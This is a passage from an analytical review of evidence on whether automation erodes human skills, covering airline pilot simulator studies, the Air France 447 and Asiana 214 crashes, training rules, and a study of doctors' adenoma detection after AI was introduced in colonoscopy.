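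When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down enough to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. The standard remedy is to lower the nose and add thrust. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had two warnings or fewer, and the other half had four to 13.

The test was hard because the cockpit had no reliable airspeed reading left, so pilots had to judge speed from the aircraft's attitude and thrust. Fifteen of the 16 eventually diagnosed the fault. Nobody gave the same problem to pilots who had spent their careers in less automated aircraft, and some of them would probably have set off the stall warning too.

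Recent practice didn't seem to help either. Seven pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. This may be because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which teaches pilots to recognise those failures but not to diagnose a strange one. However, with seven pilots in one group and nine in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

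The split between hand-eye and cognitive skills resembles what Mengelkoch and colleagues found after four months without flying, but it is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Pilots made speed errors on 38% of the assignments in the raw-data missed approach, and the same percentage flew the wrong heading when navigating by beacons. The comparison also depends on where the researchers set their error limits. A 5-knot limit on speed errors would have made the pilots' hand-eye skills look worse without changing their navigation results.

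### Mind-wandering while the automation works

Pilots are supposed to keep navigating in their heads even when the computer is doing it. For example, if the computer calculates a new point to begin the descent, the crew should check it with a rough calculation of their own. Pilots who do this get some practice at the cognitive skills on every flight, while those who let their thoughts drift get much less.

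Casner and colleagues therefore interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated to the flight. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they steered with the flight director and 7% when they flew on raw data. In the navigation test, they reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% without it.

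Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigational errors. The correlation was r = .56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that differences in mind-wandering could account for about 31% of the differences in navigational errors. Mind-wandering correlated more strongly with the number of stall warnings, at .76. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 pilots. The 95% confidence interval is about .09 to .83 for navigational errors and .42 to .91 for stall warnings.

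The researchers think pilots who habitually stop following the flight lose the skills they would otherwise practise. Casner told Inside Science, a news service, that when everything goes to plan, pilots "get invited into the lull". The researchers' explanation would fit Bainbridge's doubts about whether monitoring can keep an operator in practice.

The correlations have other possible explanations. Pilots who were tired or didn't take the session seriously might have daydreamed more and also navigated worse that day. Some pilots may be less attentive than others, with or without automation. Mind-wandering had no clear relationship with steering errors, which is slight evidence against tiredness, but the pilots made so few of those errors that a relationship would have been hard to detect. To show that years of inattention cause skill decay, researchers would have to follow pilots over time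 and measure both.

### Recent practice and precise flying

Studies that measure steering more finely have found clearer losses. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots from one European airline. The airline chose them at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. About half flew the short-haul Airbus A320 and the rest flew the long-haul A340, and both groups included captains and first officers.

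*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives more detail from the same experiment. The short-haul pilots had each made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days. The long-haul pilots had each made two to four, although they had far more flying hours. The long-haul captains averaged almost 15,000 hours, and the short-haul first officers averaged about 3,400.

In a simulated approach to Munich, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. The pilots had to fly the rest of the approach on raw data, through gusty wind and cloud that reached down to 270 feet. They followed the two radio beams of the instrument landing system, which mark the line to the runway and the angle of descent. For each beam, a needle shows how far the aircraft has strayed, measured in dots marked on the display. The licence limit is a deviation of one dot.

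Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the short-haul pilots were typically 0.12 to 0.15 dots from the centre line and the long-haul pilots 0.24 to 0.28. Vertical deviations were about 0.17 dots for the short-haul pilots and 0.31 to 0.41 for the long-haul pilots, depending on how readily the pilots corrected small deviations. The long-haul pilots deviated about twice as much, but on average were still well inside the limit.

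They also moved the control stick more. Near the runway, they tilted it in two directions at once about three quarters of the time, compared with two thirds for the short-haul pilots. Instructors on these aircraft advise correcting one direction at a time, and the pilots who mostly did so tended to fly more accurately. Bainbridge described a similar pattern in less experienced plant operators.

An earlier analysis, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared only the two most different groups, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) went outside the licence limits at some point. With so few failures, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The difference in average accuracy was much too large to attribute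 to chance.

Age is unlikely to explain the result, although the captains in that comparison were also 20 years older on average. The full sample of 126 pilots included fairly young long-haul first officers and older short-haul captains, and rank and age mattered little. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

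Differences between the aircraft are harder to rule out as an explanation. The A340 weighs more than four times as much as the A320 and approaches the runway faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the licence limits are the same for both, but Haslbeck and colleagues concede in the 2018 paper that pilots may not be able to fly them identically. The researchers could not separate the effects of practice and aircraft type on stick movements.

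The experiment doesn't fully support the subtitle of *Flying the Needles*, which says that automation "erodes" flying skills. Both groups flew highly automated aircraft but differed in how often they landed, because a long-haul pilot may spend ten hours on one flight while a short-haul pilot lands several times a day. The results are good evidence that pilots who seldom practise fly less precisely, but they don't show how much automation reduces either group's practice.

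Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, compared pilots on a single type of aircraft, which removes that problem. The 66 volunteers all flew the Boeing 737 for a British low-fare airline. Right after passing their annual licence check, they spent another half hour in the simulator. One engine was already shut down, and the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle were unavailable. The pilots had to slow the aircraft down, follow the radio beams in a crosswind, and then climb away on one engine when they could not see the runway.

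An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as flying to the standard the airline wanted. He or she rated the other 22% "tolerable", meaning safe but not a good example to others. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and almost always agreed. The results probably understate how much pilots vary in daily work, since the pilots had all just spent hours in the simulator and none who had failed the check took part.

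Ebbatson then found that the number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the previous month was significantly related to some measures of their performance, while their total career hours were not significantly related to any. Pilots had averaged about 25 flights that month but only three hand-flown approaches, and some had flown none. Those who had flown more kept a steadier speed on the way down (r = −.44 between practice and variation in speed) and tended to make smaller control movements.

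The evidence that recent hand flying matters more than hand flying earlier in a career is weaker than Ebbatson's thesis suggests. The thesis bases this conclusion on 12 significant correlations for recent practice and six for career practice. That comparison is misleading because the reported probabilities match a one-tailed test for recent practice and a stricter two-tailed test for career practice. With the stricter test for both, only five of the 12 remain, against six for career practice. The conclusion still holds for speed, because one of the five is between recent practice and steady speed, while career practice showed no relationship with how accurately the aircraft held its speed or path.

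The pilots could also choose when to switch off the autopilot, and those who flew well by hand may have enjoyed it and done it more often. An airline could find out whether practice maintains hand-flying skill by asking half its pilots, chosen at random, to hand-fly several approaches a month and testing everyone afterwards.

### Licence standards and pilots' own opinions

In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Michael Gillen, an airline captain, compared pilots with a fixed standard instead of with each other. Thirty pilots from US airlines flew five manoeuvres without a briefing. They had to take off, fly a holding pattern, follow the radio beams towards the runway, fly a missed approach, and deal with an engine failure during takeoff. They flew on raw data, with no flight director, autothrottle, flight management computer or map.

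A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 meant the pilot met the standard for an airline transport licence, and a 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected. The average grade was below 4 on all five manoeuvres, ranging from 3.2 for takeoffs to just under 2.4 for holding patterns. Pilots rarely if ever fly a holding pattern on raw data, and flying one requires them to keep track of their position as well as steer. Half the pilots in the Honeywell study got the hold wrong even with a computer's help, so the low grade is not good evidence about hand-eye skills alone.

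The licence standard is a rough substitute for an earlier test, since every pilot must once have met it. But Gillen had no scores from that time, and the pilots may have qualified on different manoeuvres or with a chance to prepare. The grades are consistent with skill decay, but they can't show how far any pilot had declined.

Gillen also asked the pilots about their own skills. About 79% agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument flying had declined over time, and a similar share said they practised it often. All 30 agreed that they could fly a takeoff, an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach using only raw data, and just over half agreed strongly. Their answers did not correlate with their grades, and Gillen concluded that they had "a false sense of confidence".

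That is a little harsh. A pilot who says "I could fly this" and earns a 3 has made small mistakes and corrected them, so the prediction didn't really fail. The missing correlation is more worrying, because it means the pilots who most needed practice didn't know it. The questions may be partly responsible, though, since answers to a statement everybody agrees with are little help in telling strong pilots from weak ones.

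Of Ebbatson's 66 pilots, 77% thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse, 16% saw no change and 7% thought they had improved. Many of those who reported an improvement were young pilots still gaining experience on large aircraft. So pilots seem to be aware of the general problem but unable to judge how well they themselves would perform.

### Why the results on hand-eye skills seem to conflict

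Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots keep their hand-eye skills reasonably well through years of flying with automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that these skills decline, and Gillen found that pilots performed below the licence standard. The experiments differ enough that all three results could be right.

| Study | Task without autopilot or flight director | Scoring | Comparison |
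|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Normal flight on a stored route | Errors beyond fixed limits | The same pilots with more automation |
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | Approach in cloud and gusty wind | Average distance from the beams | Pilots with more recent landings |
| Ebbatson | Approach and missed approach on one engine | Examiner's rating and flight data | Pilots with more recent hand flying |
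| Gillen | Five manoeuvres, also without a map | Check pilot's grade | The licence standard |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies scored pilots. Suppose one pilot stays within 0.15 dots of the beam on average and another within 0.3. The second is half as accurate by Haslbeck and Hoermann's measure, but both get a perfect score by Casner's because neither needle came near the end of its scale. When Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues counted pilots who exceeded a limit, their results looked much like Casner's. Of their 57 pilots, 14% went more than one dot above or below the descent path, and two of Casner's 16 (13%) went off it on raw data. The limits differed, but a large majority flew acceptably in both experiments.

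Skill loss is also easier to detect in harder tasks. Casner's pilots made few errors on the raw-data approach and many in the busy missed approach. Ebbatson found most of the relationships between performance and career practice during the missed approach on one engine. A pilot who is slightly out of practice can often compensate by concentrating harder on steering if nothing else needs attention. Gillen's pilots had little attention to spare because they had to steer and work out their position at the same time.

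The comparisons also measure different things. Casner's comparison measures how much the flight director helps a pilot now. A pilot who had lost no skill would probably still fly more accurately with it than without it, so the difference doesn't measure skill decay. Haslbeck and Hoermann come closer to measuring decay because they compare pilots who had little recent practice with pilots who had more, on the same task.

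Gillen looked for the same difference between long-haul and short-haul pilots and didn't find it. His sample had only 12 pilots of large, mostly long-haul aircraft and 18 of smaller ones, graded on a five-point scale. A test that small can reliably detect only a gap of about one standard deviation or more. The pilots of the larger aircraft had also flown more of the older, less automated types, which may have offset their lack of recent practice. The result from 126 pilots, with accuracy measured continuously, is stronger evidence.

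The tests suggest that pilots who seldom fly by hand become less precise but mostly remain safe in normal conditions. Their safety margin is smaller when the workload rises. The evidence on cognitive skills is more alarming but rests largely on Casner's study of 16 pilots, which had no comparison group.

### Comparisons with less automation

Unlike these four studies, an experiment that Veillette published in 1995 included a group that had worked without modern automation. According to Ebbatson, Veillette tested pilots of two versions of the same basic jet, one with mechanical instruments and little automation and the other with electronic displays and extensive automation. When flying by hand, pilots of the automated version followed courses and approaches significantly less accurately.

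This is the most direct comparison of airline pilots with different exposure to automation, and it found a loss in hand-eye skills. A serious weakness is that Veillette collected no detailed information about each pilot's career or recent hand flying, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Performance within the automated group varied a lot, which suggests some of its pilots had practised far more than others. The comparison would be almost impossible to repeat today, because hardly any airline pilots still fly without this automation.

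Researchers can still control how much automation people use if they choose a task simple enough to teach. Volz and Dorneich (2020) did this with flight-planning calculations in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*. All participants first did the task manually. Then one group kept working manually, one used an automated aid, and one alternated between the two. Volz's thesis (2018) describes the original form of the experiment, which had five trials and compared how much each group changed between the first and the last.

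Before choosing the task, Volz interviewed pilots to find out which skills flight planning requires and which might fade. Calculation and estimation seemed the most vulnerable, and in the experiment both had declined after nine weeks. When people returned to the manual method after a period without it, they took longer and found the work more demanding. Using the automated aid in the meantime did not maintain their skills.

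The design is much closer to a proper test of deskilling than Casner's because it has both earlier scores and a comparison group. But nine weeks of planning exercises are very different from a twenty-year career. The manual group also got more practice with every trial, so part of any gap between the groups may reflect skill that the automation group never learned rather than skill it lost. The extra time and effort people needed when they returned to the manual method are better evidence of forgetting.

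Volz and Dorneich's result also suggests that following what the computer does may not be enough to keep pilots in practice. Their participants worked on the same kind of problem throughout and saw the answers, but this didn't maintain their ability to calculate them. The experiment didn't test whether checking each answer with a rough calculation, as airline crews are supposed to do, would have worked better.

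## Accident reports, airline surveys and rules on manual practice

People who argue that automation has made pilots worse often point to two crashes, Air France 447 in 2009 and Asiana 214 in 2013. Investigators criticised the manual flying in both, but they also found confusing equipment, gaps in training and poor coordination between the pilots. It is therefore hard to tell how much a lack of skill contributed to either crash, and even harder to tell whether the pilots had lost the skill or never had it.

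### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit when the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the flight control computers switched to a backup mode in which they no longer prevent a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

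The aircraft was flying level and needed only moderate corrections to keep it from rolling. The copilot at the controls moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go and pulled it back. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The copilot at the controls lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

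A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. After reaching about 38,000 feet, the aircraft fell at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

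The crew had trouble with both hand-eye and cognitive skills. The copilot at the controls made movements that were too large, and although both copilots realised that they had lost their airspeed readings, neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The BEA attributed these weaknesses mainly to training. Neither copilot had trained at high altitude in manual handling or in that procedure. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the stall warning was coming. At cruising altitude, an aircraft flies much closer to the angle that sets off the warning.

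They had also made few landings in the previous 30 days. The copilot at the controls had flown 61 hours but landed only once, and the other had landed twice. The long-haul pilots who flew less precisely in Haslbeck and Hoermann's experiment had made two to four landings in a month. But how often pilots land is a poor guide to how well they will handle an aircraft at 35,000 feet, where airline pilots hardly ever fly by hand. An internal Air France review found that the flying of some long-haul and newly trained pilots was "sometimes poor", which could reflect lack of practice, lack of experience or both.

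The investigators named many other causes. The cockpit displayed a stream of failure messages, but none indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed. The flight director's command bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one point they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose, the correct response, could make it start again. The captain had left without clearly putting either copilot in charge. The industry knew that ice could block the probes, but had not recognised that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure.

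### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was training to be a captain on the 777, and the captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes the crash that followed.

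The crew agreed to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and by then the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected a different autopilot mode. But the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode where it no longer controlled the speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

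At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the correct speed, 137 knots, but its engines were still idling and it was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the approach. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late for the aircraft to do so. The tail broke off when the aircraft struck a seawall. Three of the 307 people on board died.

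The NTSB's investigation slides, *Operational Factors*, describe the pilot as "experienced" but lacking "critical flying skills". He was making his first visual approach in a real 777 without a radio beam to indicate the angle of descent, and he found the prospect stressful. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown the 777 by hand more during training. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked Asiana to provide more manual flying in training and on passenger flights. Asiana later added straight-in visual approaches to its training, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

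Even so, the NTSB did not list a decline in manual skill among the causes. The causes it listed were the crew's poor management of the descent, the pilot's accidental deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and the delay in abandoning the approach. The contributing factors were complex automation that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described poorly, poor communication, inadequate training in visual approaches, weak supervision and fatigue.

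The crew's misunderstanding of the automation mattered at least as much as their handling of the controls. If both flight director switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed and held 137 knots. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* quotes Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, as saying the pilots had "over-relied on automated systems that they didn't fully understand". More practice at raw-data flying might have helped the pilot notice the loss of speed, but it would not have taught him how the autothrottle worked.

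### Why accidents are weak evidence of skill decay

An accident can show that a pilot lacked a needed skill, but investigators can't establish that automation eroded it unless they know how well the same pilot used to perform. Neither report measures this, and in both cases the pilots seem at least as likely to have never learned the skill as to have lost it. The Air France copilots had never trained in high-altitude handling. The Asiana pilot had little experience of flying a 777 by hand, though he may once have done similar approaches well in other aircraft. Automation can still be partly responsible when pilots never learn a skill, since an airline that uses it as much as possible gives new pilots fewer chances to learn.

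A second difficulty is that successful takeovers seldom lead to a long public report. The BEA looked at earlier flights whose crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews had often doubted the stall warning too, and many had not applied the procedure, but their aircraft had stayed fairly close to their flight paths. A crash after the same failure therefore needs a more specific explanation than years of flying with automation. In the simulator test by Casner and colleagues, 15 of 16 pilots set off the stall warning when all the airspeed readings were wrong, but 14 lowered the nose at the first warning.

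Surprise also matters. The Air France crew had been cruising quietly when alarms sounded, and they had only seconds to understand a rare failure. Bainbridge pointed out that a person with intact skills can still fail when taking over from automation because they lack an up-to-date understanding of the process.

Counting many accidents has the same problems as studying one. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, identified 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which crews of commercial passenger jets lost control in flight. In 41 of them (56%), the safety reports cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. This category is broad enough to include errors by highly skilled pilots, who could be slow to recognise a problem because they were distracted, or make the wrong input because they misread a faulty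 instrument. Leonidov acknowledges that it is difficult to isolate the effect of skill loss on accident rates.

### Fewer accidents despite weaker skills

Airline accidents have become much rarer as automation has spread. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) credits automation with a substantial part of this improvement. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) explains that automation makes routine flying more precise, reduces opportunities for error and leaves crews more time to monitor the flight. Loss of control is now very rare but often deadly. Leonidov's 73 cases occurred in about 450 million flight hours, or one for every six million hours. Leonidov cites 30 such accidents between 2012 and 2016, which killed 949 people.

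This safety record is compatible with some loss of skill, because the number of accidents depends on how often pilots have to take over as well as how well they do it:

accidents = number of difficult takeovers × share that end in an accident

A falling accident rate doesn't show whether pilots have become less skilled. As an invented example, suppose better automation reduces difficult takeovers from 100 to 10 per million flights, while loss of skill doubles the share that end in an accident from 1% to 2%. Accidents then fall from 1 to 0.2 per million flights even though pilots are less skilled. The rate alone doesn't show how much automation has helped either, because engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control have improved too.

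By the same calculation, banning the autopilot would be a poor remedy for skill loss. Passengers benefit because pilots rarely have to take over from it, and they would benefit further if pilots handled the remaining takeovers better. Airlines therefore need a way for pilots to practise without adding much risk to ordinary flights.

### What airlines know, and why pilots avoid practice

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of the training managers and chief pilots surveyed at airlines around the world admitted to having limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. Sunjoo Advani, who heads the firm International Development of Technology, conducted the survey and presented the results in 2025, working with Kathy Abbott of the FAA.

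The article gives the number of airlines as 22 in one place and 23 in another. The correct number is probably 23, because the article reports that 17% of airlines trained manual flying only in simulators. That matches 4 out of 23, but no whole number out of 22 rounds to 17%. The 30% with limited knowledge would then be seven airlines. With so few airlines surveyed, the results give only a rough indication of what airlines across the industry think.

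All the European airlines said they knew how proficient their pilots were. Advani was sceptical of some of these answers. One was that the safety department monitored the pilots, which he thought should be the training department's job. The European airlines also all said they trained manual flying both in simulators and on passenger flights. Most respondents worldwide favoured practice on passenger flights, but they disagreed about whether it should be compulsory.

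Their comments suggest several reasons why pilots avoid practising manual flying. Some airlines discourage or prohibit it on passenger flights. Pilots also worry about flight data monitoring, in which an airline checks recorded flights for deviations from set limits. A pilot who flies slightly less precisely by hand than the autopilot would could be flagged. Less experienced pilots, who have more to learn, practise less than experienced ones.

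Other surveys suggest that airline policy is an obstacle. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* reports that only 36% of pilots in a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions. Some restrictions are sensible, so the other airlines did not necessarily oppose practice. In Halldale's *APATS 2025 Keynote Urges Manual Flying Skills Training* (2025), Mitch Fox of the Flight Safety Foundation's Asia Pacific centre makes the stronger claim that 76% of airline procedures discourage manual practice.

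Advani also described evidence from outside the survey. Flight data from one non-European airline showed that 25 to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, which is poor technique but didn't necessarily lead to a bad landing. He also described a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight and level with the automation off and the flight controls in their most basic mode. Halldale takes all this as a sign that manual skills are degrading. However, the survey didn't test anyone's flying, and the flight data didn't show whether the pilots had used less rudder earlier in their careers. The examiner may never have had much practice in that mode.

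### Recent experience, checks and official guidance

Regulators generally require airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and three landings in their type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The more experienced Air France copilot had last landed an A330 on 9 March, so he flew the outward leg to Rio himself to keep his qualification valid.

The general US rules, which also cover private pilots, are stricter for flying that depends more on cognitive skills. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by visual rules if they carry no passengers, but they lose the right to fly by instrument rules after six months. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that regulators used the 1971 experiment on forgetting to guide such limits.

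Airline pilots in the United States and Europe must also pass annual proficiency checks in a simulator, according to Leonidov, as well as line checks, in which an examiner watches the crew on a normal flight. The line checks mostly assess whether pilots follow procedures and work well together. Manual flying is usually a short part of a larger simulator exercise, and neither the US nor the European rules require pilots to practise it more often than at the annual check. Since 2019, regulators have also required training in preventing and recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft reaches a dangerous attitude or speed. The FAA's revised training rule for airlines puts more emphasis on manual handling and adds recovery from stalls and upsets.

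Official guidance goes further than the rules but is not binding. The FAA issued safety alerts about manual flying in 2013 and 2017. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the second encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually on passenger flights as well as in training, when crews judged it safe. Advisory Circular 120-123, the FAA's 2022 guidance on flightpath management, recommends that each airline's policy identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on normal flights. It also warns that a policy that covers only how to use automation can shift responsibility for the flight path from the pilots to the machine.

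EASA is more cautious. Its June 2025 bulletin encourages airlines to emphasise manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on passenger flights, but says they should first carefully assess factors such as workload, weather, traffic and the crew's experience. EASA found that European airlines' policies ranged from requiring full automation except for takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. It decided the safety concern did not justify a binding directive.

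EASA's conditions for manual flying also include staying outside the airspace where aircraft cruise with reduced vertical separation, roughly 29,000 to 41,000 feet. Air France 447 was in that airspace when its autopilot disconnected. Pilots who follow this advice can practise approaches on passenger flights but need a simulator to learn how an airliner handles at cruising altitude. The BEA recommended regular exercises in recognising and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude.

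In the bulletin, EASA also wants airlines to use flight data monitoring to see whether manual flying makes flights less precise, and to adjust their policies accordingly. This is a sensible way to limit risk, but it could work against the bulletin's purpose, because pilots told airlines in Advani's survey that the monitoring deters them from practising. An airline could reduce the problem by expecting small deviations during practice and treating them as information for the training department.

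### Do these measures preserve skill?

The minimum recent experience that the rules require is probably not enough. In the month before Haslbeck and Hoermann's experiment, the long-haul pilots had landed two to four times as often as the 90-day rule requires, but they still flew about half as accurately as the short-haul pilots. In the Honeywell study, three of the eight pilots who met the FAA's requirement programmed the holding pattern wrongly. The rules also count a landing equally whether the pilot disconnected the autopilot 20 minutes or one minute before touchdown.

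Annual checks catch serious weaknesses, but pilots who pass them still vary widely in ability. Ebbatson tested pilots who had just passed, and an examiner rated 22% of them below the standard their airline wanted. Simulator exercises can also be too predictable. The BEA noted that pilots more or less know which failures to expect, so they don't learn how surprise affects them.

The evidence that practice restores skill is stronger. The relearning experiments and the return of experienced crews after the pandemic justify refresher training after a known absence, but they don't show how much manual flying a pilot needs each month to avoid losing skill.

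The best evidence for practice on passenger flights is Ebbatson's finding that pilots who had recently flown more approaches by hand held a steadier speed. Because those pilots chose when to practise, the finding only weakly supports requiring all pilots to practise. For the *SAFO Survey for Training*, funded by the FAA, the research organisation MITRE asked airlines what they had done in response to the 2017 alert. The answers could show how many airlines had changed their policies, but finding out whether their pilots had improved would require testing them.

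Leonidov proposes a programme that combines simulator sessions with manual flying on passenger flights, and uses a mathematical model to estimate how often pilots should practise. The model assumes that skill declines exponentially:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

R(0) is the skill level after practice, R(t) is the level after a time t without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov wants pilots to practise again before their skill falls below 80% of its starting level. Setting R(t) to 0.8 × R(0) gives the longest allowable interval:

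t = −ln(0.8) ÷ λ ≈ 0.22 ÷ λ

If λ is 0.05 a month, a pilot can wait about four and a half months, but if it is 0.10, the wait is just over two months. The schedule therefore depends heavily on a rate that researchers have not measured well for airline pilots. Leonidov bases the rate for cognitive skills on Casner's experiment, which tested each pilot only once and so could not measure how fast they forgot. The 80% threshold is also a training convention, and nobody has shown that pilots can handle a takeover safely just above it but not just below it.

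## What happened in other workplaces when the tool was unavailable

Airlines seldom take automation away from their pilots, so most tests of pilots' unaided performance take place in simulators. In some other jobs, people have had to do real work without a tool they were used to, because it was switched off on certain days for a trial, their company replaced it, or it broke down. Some did worse than before they had the tool, and others did better.

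### Polish doctors on days without AI

The most discussed case comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the lining of the large bowel. The doctor looks for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. Some clinics use AI that marks possible polyps on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer cancers later.

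*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres used it on some dates and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

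detection rate before = 226 ÷ 795 = 28.4%

detection rate after = 145 ÷ 648 = 22.4%

The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience, so the fall can't be explained by a failure to learn the skill in the first place.

The deskilling result comes from comparing the months before AI was introduced with the months after, and nobody assigned patients or doctors to those periods at random. The study was part of a randomised trial, but the trial assigned AI to dates at random once the system was in place, which allows a fair comparison between days with and without AI during that later period. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who went through the same winter without AI.

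### What else changed that winter

Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, reviewed the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) and called differences between the patients a major concern. The median patient was 62 years old before AI arrived and 59 afterward. Age matters because the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. The share of men also rose, from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI arrived. But adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

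Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for an examination, and the number of these diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the count leaves out screening colonoscopies. If diagnostic work mainly replaced them, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

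The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends pulling the camera back. Zhou pointed out that this could have significantly affected detection. A doctor who hurries will miss adenomas even if their skill has not declined.

With only 19 doctors, a few can also strongly affect the overall result. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them patients of the five women. The fall was larger at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good spell to be followed by a more ordinary one.

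Another objection is that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly in the study. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That 20% drop is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the counts varied too much from patient to patient for it to reach significance. Advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the study could not have ruled out a fall of nearly half.

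On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%, which is lower than the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. If they had only become worse at working without AI, their detection rate with it should have been at least 28.4%. Perhaps the doctors had started to search less carefully on all days and the AI only partly made up for it, or perhaps the patients who came in that winter had fewer adenomas to find. The difference could also be chance, so it doesn't show which explanation is right, but it fits a general change over time at least as well as it fits deskilling.

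Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude from the same figures that trials comparing days with and without AI will exaggerate how much it helps if using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it.

### Lost skill or changed habits

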